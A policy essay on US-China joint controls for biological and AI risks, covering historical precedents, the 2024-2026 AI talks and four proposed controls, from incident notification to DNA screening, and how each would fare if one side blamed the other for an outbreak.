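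The United States had proposed a direct link to Moscow six months before the Cuban missile crisis, and talks on a nuclear test ban had begun in 1958. Those talks had stalled over inspections, because the Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets offered no more than three. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The crisis made leaders more willing to sign agreements they could check for themselves, but it did not settle the question of underground tests, which required trust, and both countries continued them.

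China denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers, and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. That dispute is a precedent for Chinese suspicion that American talk of AI safety is a way to keep China in second place.

Chernobyl is a closer parallel to a laboratory accident. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The concealed accident led the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including both superpowers, five months later to adopt a convention that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before. The parallel is limited, though, because the radiation showed where it came from, nobody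 suspected an attack, and few people outside the Soviet Union could attribute a relative's death to the accident.

#### Cooperation on disease

The campaign against smallpox began without a crisis between the superpowers. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to WHO's annual assembly that the world eradicate the disease. The United States and the Soviet Union had already eliminated it at home but still had to vaccinate against imported cases, so both stood to save money. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led WHO's intensified campaign from 1967. The work continued through the Vietnam War, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

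During the campaign to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was secretly producing the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons official. The campaign succeeded anyway because it depended on vaccinating people and finding cases rather than on Soviet honesty about weapons, but it did nothing to reveal the weapons programme.

Cooperation between the United States and China grew in a similar way after SARS. In 2005 their health ministries set up a joint programme on new infectious diseases, and American specialists helped train Chinese epidemiologists. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequences on the day the government announced the first cases, and American laboratories soon had samples. The next year, health workers from both countries helped fight Ebola in West Africa.

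The joint work on H7N9 shows that years of ordinary contact can make a government quicker to share what it knows. It is weak evidence of how a government would act if blamed for an outbreak, because Washington was not accusing Beijing of causing this one. The programme also gave Americans no right to enter a laboratory or demand records.

#### Disaster diplomacy

Disaster diplomacy is the study of whether disasters help enemies make peace. Ilan Kelman, the field's leading author, concluded in his 2012 book *Disaster Diplomacy* that disasters can speed up cooperation already under way for other reasons but seldom start it, and that the effect often fades.

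Greece and Turkey are the usual example of disasters improving relations between rivals. Earthquakes struck both countries in August and September 1999, each sent rescuers to the other, and relations improved markedly. But their foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had opposite effects in two civil wars. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the government and rebels were already exploring talks, and they signed a peace agreement within eight months. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarrelled over who would distribute the aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006.

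A government cannot sensibly blame its enemy for an earthquake or a tsunami, but during COVID-19 blame got in the way of aid. In March 2020 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, refused American help against the virus, citing a baseless theory that the United States had made it. Relations were already terrible and he might have refused anyway, but an accusation lets a leader present refusing help as self-defence.

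By Kelman's reasoning, the most useful question about a future outbreak is what Washington and Beijing will already have under way when it begins.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on dangerous biology, was weak from the start because it did not provide for inspections. When diplomats drafted it around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States, which had just given up its own biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones, did not think inspectors could reliably find a hidden programme, because medicine uses the same equipment. The treaty instead relies on complaints to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an inquiry.

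From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to the treaty for checking compliance. Governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

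Supporters of the protocol replied that a country that cheated would at least have to work around the visits, and that no better option was available. The American objection that visits would fail to detect cheating was stronger than the objection that they would expose secrets, because the draft let hosts cover sensitive equipment during visits.

The anthrax letters came two months after the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and they did not change its view of inspections. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate altogether, and its officials named Iraq, North Korea and others as likely violators. This suggests that a biological attack does not naturally push governments towards joint controls, though the letters killed five people, far fewer than a pandemic would.

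#### Trump's proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". In the same passage he said that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused a devastating pandemic. He therefore used blame to argue for a joint control, a small example of how blame could lead to cooperation.

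Trump gave few details, and the convention still has no verification system. A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed what he and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington, including on AI, tariffs and drug crime, but not on biological weapons. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative had urged the two presidents to begin work at that summit on the risk that AI would help people make such weapons.

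AI could do part of the verification by comparing what a country declares with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and picking out sites that do not fit. Inspectors would still have to visit those sites, and governments have resisted such visits for 50 years. Beijing would also want to know who had trained the software and on what data. Chinese officials say they want talks on a binding verification protocol to resume, but they would find it hard to accept a system presented as the answer to reckless research in China.

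### American and Chinese talks on AI

Official talks on AI began under President Biden, when US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold such a meeting. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either government, since neither has said it wants a machine to make that decision, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

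#### Beijing, May 2026

Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The immediate worry was hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious weaknesses in banks' software, and according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system. The same reasoning applies at least as well to biology, because neither government gains if a small group can make a virus.

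Observers disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a commentary saying the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned the technology competition. The sceptics were closer to the truth at the time, since the two sides did not formally set up a dialogue until September.

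#### New York and Washington, September 2026

Before the next round, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks, and he expected the talks to cover both open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the administration was meanwhile rejecting industry calls to slow down, saying it was racing China.

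Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 19 and 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

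The meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under them. This arrangement puts AI on the agenda of regular talks that both governments care about. It also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and soybeans, so a breakdown over trade could end the AI dialogue too.

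Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' sentences together, and they are nearly identical. Both governments announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

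Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to China's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

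#### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanges on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. He warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working, which VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) treated as a concrete measure of progress.

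The results that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November were mostly spoken:

- Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this.
- Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
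- Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions. The Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* carries the interview.

The Chinese summary also promised greater cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the summit went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had moved days earlier to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete.

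#### What each side wants from the talks

China asks for a relationship built on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but in practice it objects to measures that would stop it from catching up, including the slowdown that American executives called for in September. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, but that the two countries could still cooperate where they share interests.

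Bessent said in May that talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, and that it would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then take them to the world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve talks. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he calls an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

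An accusation over an outbreak would strain both governments' positions. Beijing would hardly feel respected while Washington blamed it for deaths, and Washington might lose interest in talks if American officials thought the US lead was shrinking. Both governments do fear what private groups could do. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security, discusses a shared concern about AI-assisted biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

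### Four controls and a blame crisis

Proposals for joint controls on biology and AI differ in how much each government would have to reveal, and therefore in how much the two governments would have to trust each other before an outbreak.

| Control | What each government gives up | Trust needed beforehand | Likely effect of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy | Little | Officials may stop answering |
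| Screening of DNA orders | Very little, since companies do the work | Little | Probably continues |
| Biological safeguards for AI models | Some freedom over releases | Some | Each side doubts what it can't test |
| Shared investigation rules | Control over access to its laboratories | A great deal | Fails unless agreed in advance |

#### Incident notification

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a notification system requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He suggests named contacts, emergency procedures and agreed categories of incident, which would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

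As announced, the AI channel might not cover an outbreak. Suppose a severe new virus appears in Chengdu and its genome looks altered. Nobody would know for weeks, if ever, whether someone used an AI model to alter it, so neither government would be sure that an AI incident had occurred. Officials need a trigger they can observe, such as an unexplained outbreak with signs of engineering, or an AI company's discovery that a customer is trying to build a pathogen.

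A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for reporting outbreaks. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A government could report something unexplained without admitting fault. After an outbreak, a similar message might contain the genome, the dates and places of the first known cases, and a request that laboratories and AI companies in both countries keep their records.

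Crisis communication links between Washington and Beijing have a discouraging record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials can show anger by refusing calls, and an accusation of mass killing would make them very angry. Using the links every month would help, because refusing a call would then break a habit that both sides valued.

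Governments also fear being penalized for reporting. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the world about the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and dozens of countries then restricted travel from southern Africa. A notification agreement would work better if it limited the penalties for reporting promptly. It would also need to include the AI companies, which hold much of the evidence. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, says the present plan leaves them out.

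#### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many do this voluntarily through an industry group that has included Chinese and American companies, but a buyer can look for a less careful company. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

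Under a joint control, both governments would require every seller on their territory to screen orders to the same minimum standard. Neither would need to trust the other's intentions, since each could send disguised test orders to companies in the other country and see which were filled. They could agree in advance on how many tests to run and how to report failures, so that a test would not look like an attack.

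Encryption can ease the problem of secrecy in screening DNA orders. A shared list of dangerous sequences could teach a terrorist what to make, and companies don't want rivals to see their customers' designs. In 2020 cryptographers from the United States, Europe and China, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, described a way to check encrypted orders against an encrypted list without either party seeing the other's data.

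Screening of DNA orders would probably survive best if one government accused the other of causing a pandemic, because it operates thousands of times a day without diplomats. It can help stop private groups, which both governments fear, but it does almost nothing about the military laboratories that each suspects the other of running, because a state programme can make its own DNA. AI design tools can also produce altered sequences that a simple comparison misses. Microsoft researchers showed this for toxins in 2025, then helped to write software updates that caught most of the altered designs.

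In 2021, during the dispute over COVID-19, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies completed guidelines for codes of conduct in biology. The guidelines are voluntary and require little of either government, which helps explain why the dispute did not stop the work.

#### Biological safeguards for AI models

Under one form of joint control, each government would make its companies test advanced models for dangerous biological help before release, and restrict or withhold those that gave too much. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is a first step towards this. The exchange could cover how to run and score tests and what result should stop a release, without sharing the dangerous questions.

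Verification would be uneven because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can download and test them without asking, as they already do. Chinese officials can test the public versions of American models, but not the versions that companies keep in-house. If Washington wanted reciprocal safeguards, it would have to offer Beijing some assurance about those unreleased models, perhaps through testers from a third country.

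If terrorists used an open-weight model, no agreement could recall it, and the two governments could only agree on rules for future releases. They would also disagree about fairness, because a ban on publishing the weights of capable models would mainly affect Chinese companies, while a rule about access to hosted models would mainly affect American ones. A common limit on models' biological capabilities, however they are distributed, would be easier to defend.

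A further obstacle is the United States' opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which Trump stated at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Safeguards that each country enforces under its own law might avoid that objection, but an international regulator would not.

#### Shared investigation rules

Two governments could agree before any outbreak on which experts may investigate, which records a laboratory must keep, and how soon a team may enter. Such an agreement would do more than any other control to settle an accusation, but it is also the control a government is least likely to accept once accused.

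Russia, Britain and the United States tried something similar in September 1992, when they agreed to open biological sites to each other, starting with non-military ones. The agreement came after the private visits that followed Vladimir Pasechnik's defection. British and American teams visited Russian institutes, and Russian teams visited American sites, including facilities of the drug company Pfizer. The process had collapsed by about 1996. Russia would not open its military laboratories on terms the others accepted, and American companies disliked having Russian officials on their premises. The three governments were on better terms then than Washington and Beijing are now.

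Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though the host may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear political damage if an inspection finds nothing, or a demand for a similar inspection in their own country.

A smaller agreement would be more realistic. Each government could promise that, when a serious outbreak has an unknown origin, laboratories within a set distance of the first cases will preserve their records, samples and staff blood tests under seal. No foreigners would enter the laboratories at first. This would protect evidence during the weeks when both sides were angriest and leave the argument over access for later. A guilty government could still destroy its records, but it would be breaking a specific commitment, and a member of staff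 might reveal it.

### The case against joint controls

Many American officials think China would sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention, expanding its biological weapons programme while the treaty was in force. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt American commitments, because the United States withdrew from WHO and from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

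How much cheating matters depends on what the agreement controls. If Beijing secretly kept a weapons laboratory but made its DNA companies screen every order, Americans would still be safer from a terrorist who tried to buy from one of those companies, and Washington would lose nothing by screening as well. But under an agreement to slow AI development, a country that cheated would move ahead of one that complied. The pacts that usually broke down in the Intelligence Rising games were of this second kind, agreements to slow down or to build the technology together.

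Joint controls could also reveal secrets. A rival may learn from an incident report which systems are weak or what an unreleased model can do, and inspectors may be spies. China raised the fear of spying when it turned away the Red Cross in 1952. That fear later proved reasonable, when American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. Encrypted screening, sealed records and experts from third countries reduce the risk but do not remove it, and they don't solve the problem for military laboratories. The four controls are therefore harder to agree on the closer they get to the places each side most wants to see.

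Another complaint is that a government may use talks to buy time. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) argues that the United States should keep its leverage over technology and judge the summits by whether China carries out its commitments rather than by the number of new agreements. Some Chinese observers suspect the United States of using talks to buy time.

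Harding's standard is a good one for both countries. For the incident channel, it would mean asking whether each government has named the people who answer, defined an incident and run a test call. None of the four controls requires either side to stop training models, so neither side would gain much from delay. Officials might still soften or postpone export controls to protect the talks, as Trump held back sanctions in 2019, but the November chip rule went ahead despite the talks.

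The objection most relevant to an outbreak is that talks stop when relations break down. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan, a far milder dispute than an accusation of causing a pandemic. A dialogue based on meetings would probably stop in the same way. Screening rules written into each country's law, and laboratories' compliance with existing orders to preserve their records, could continue even if the two governments refused to meet.
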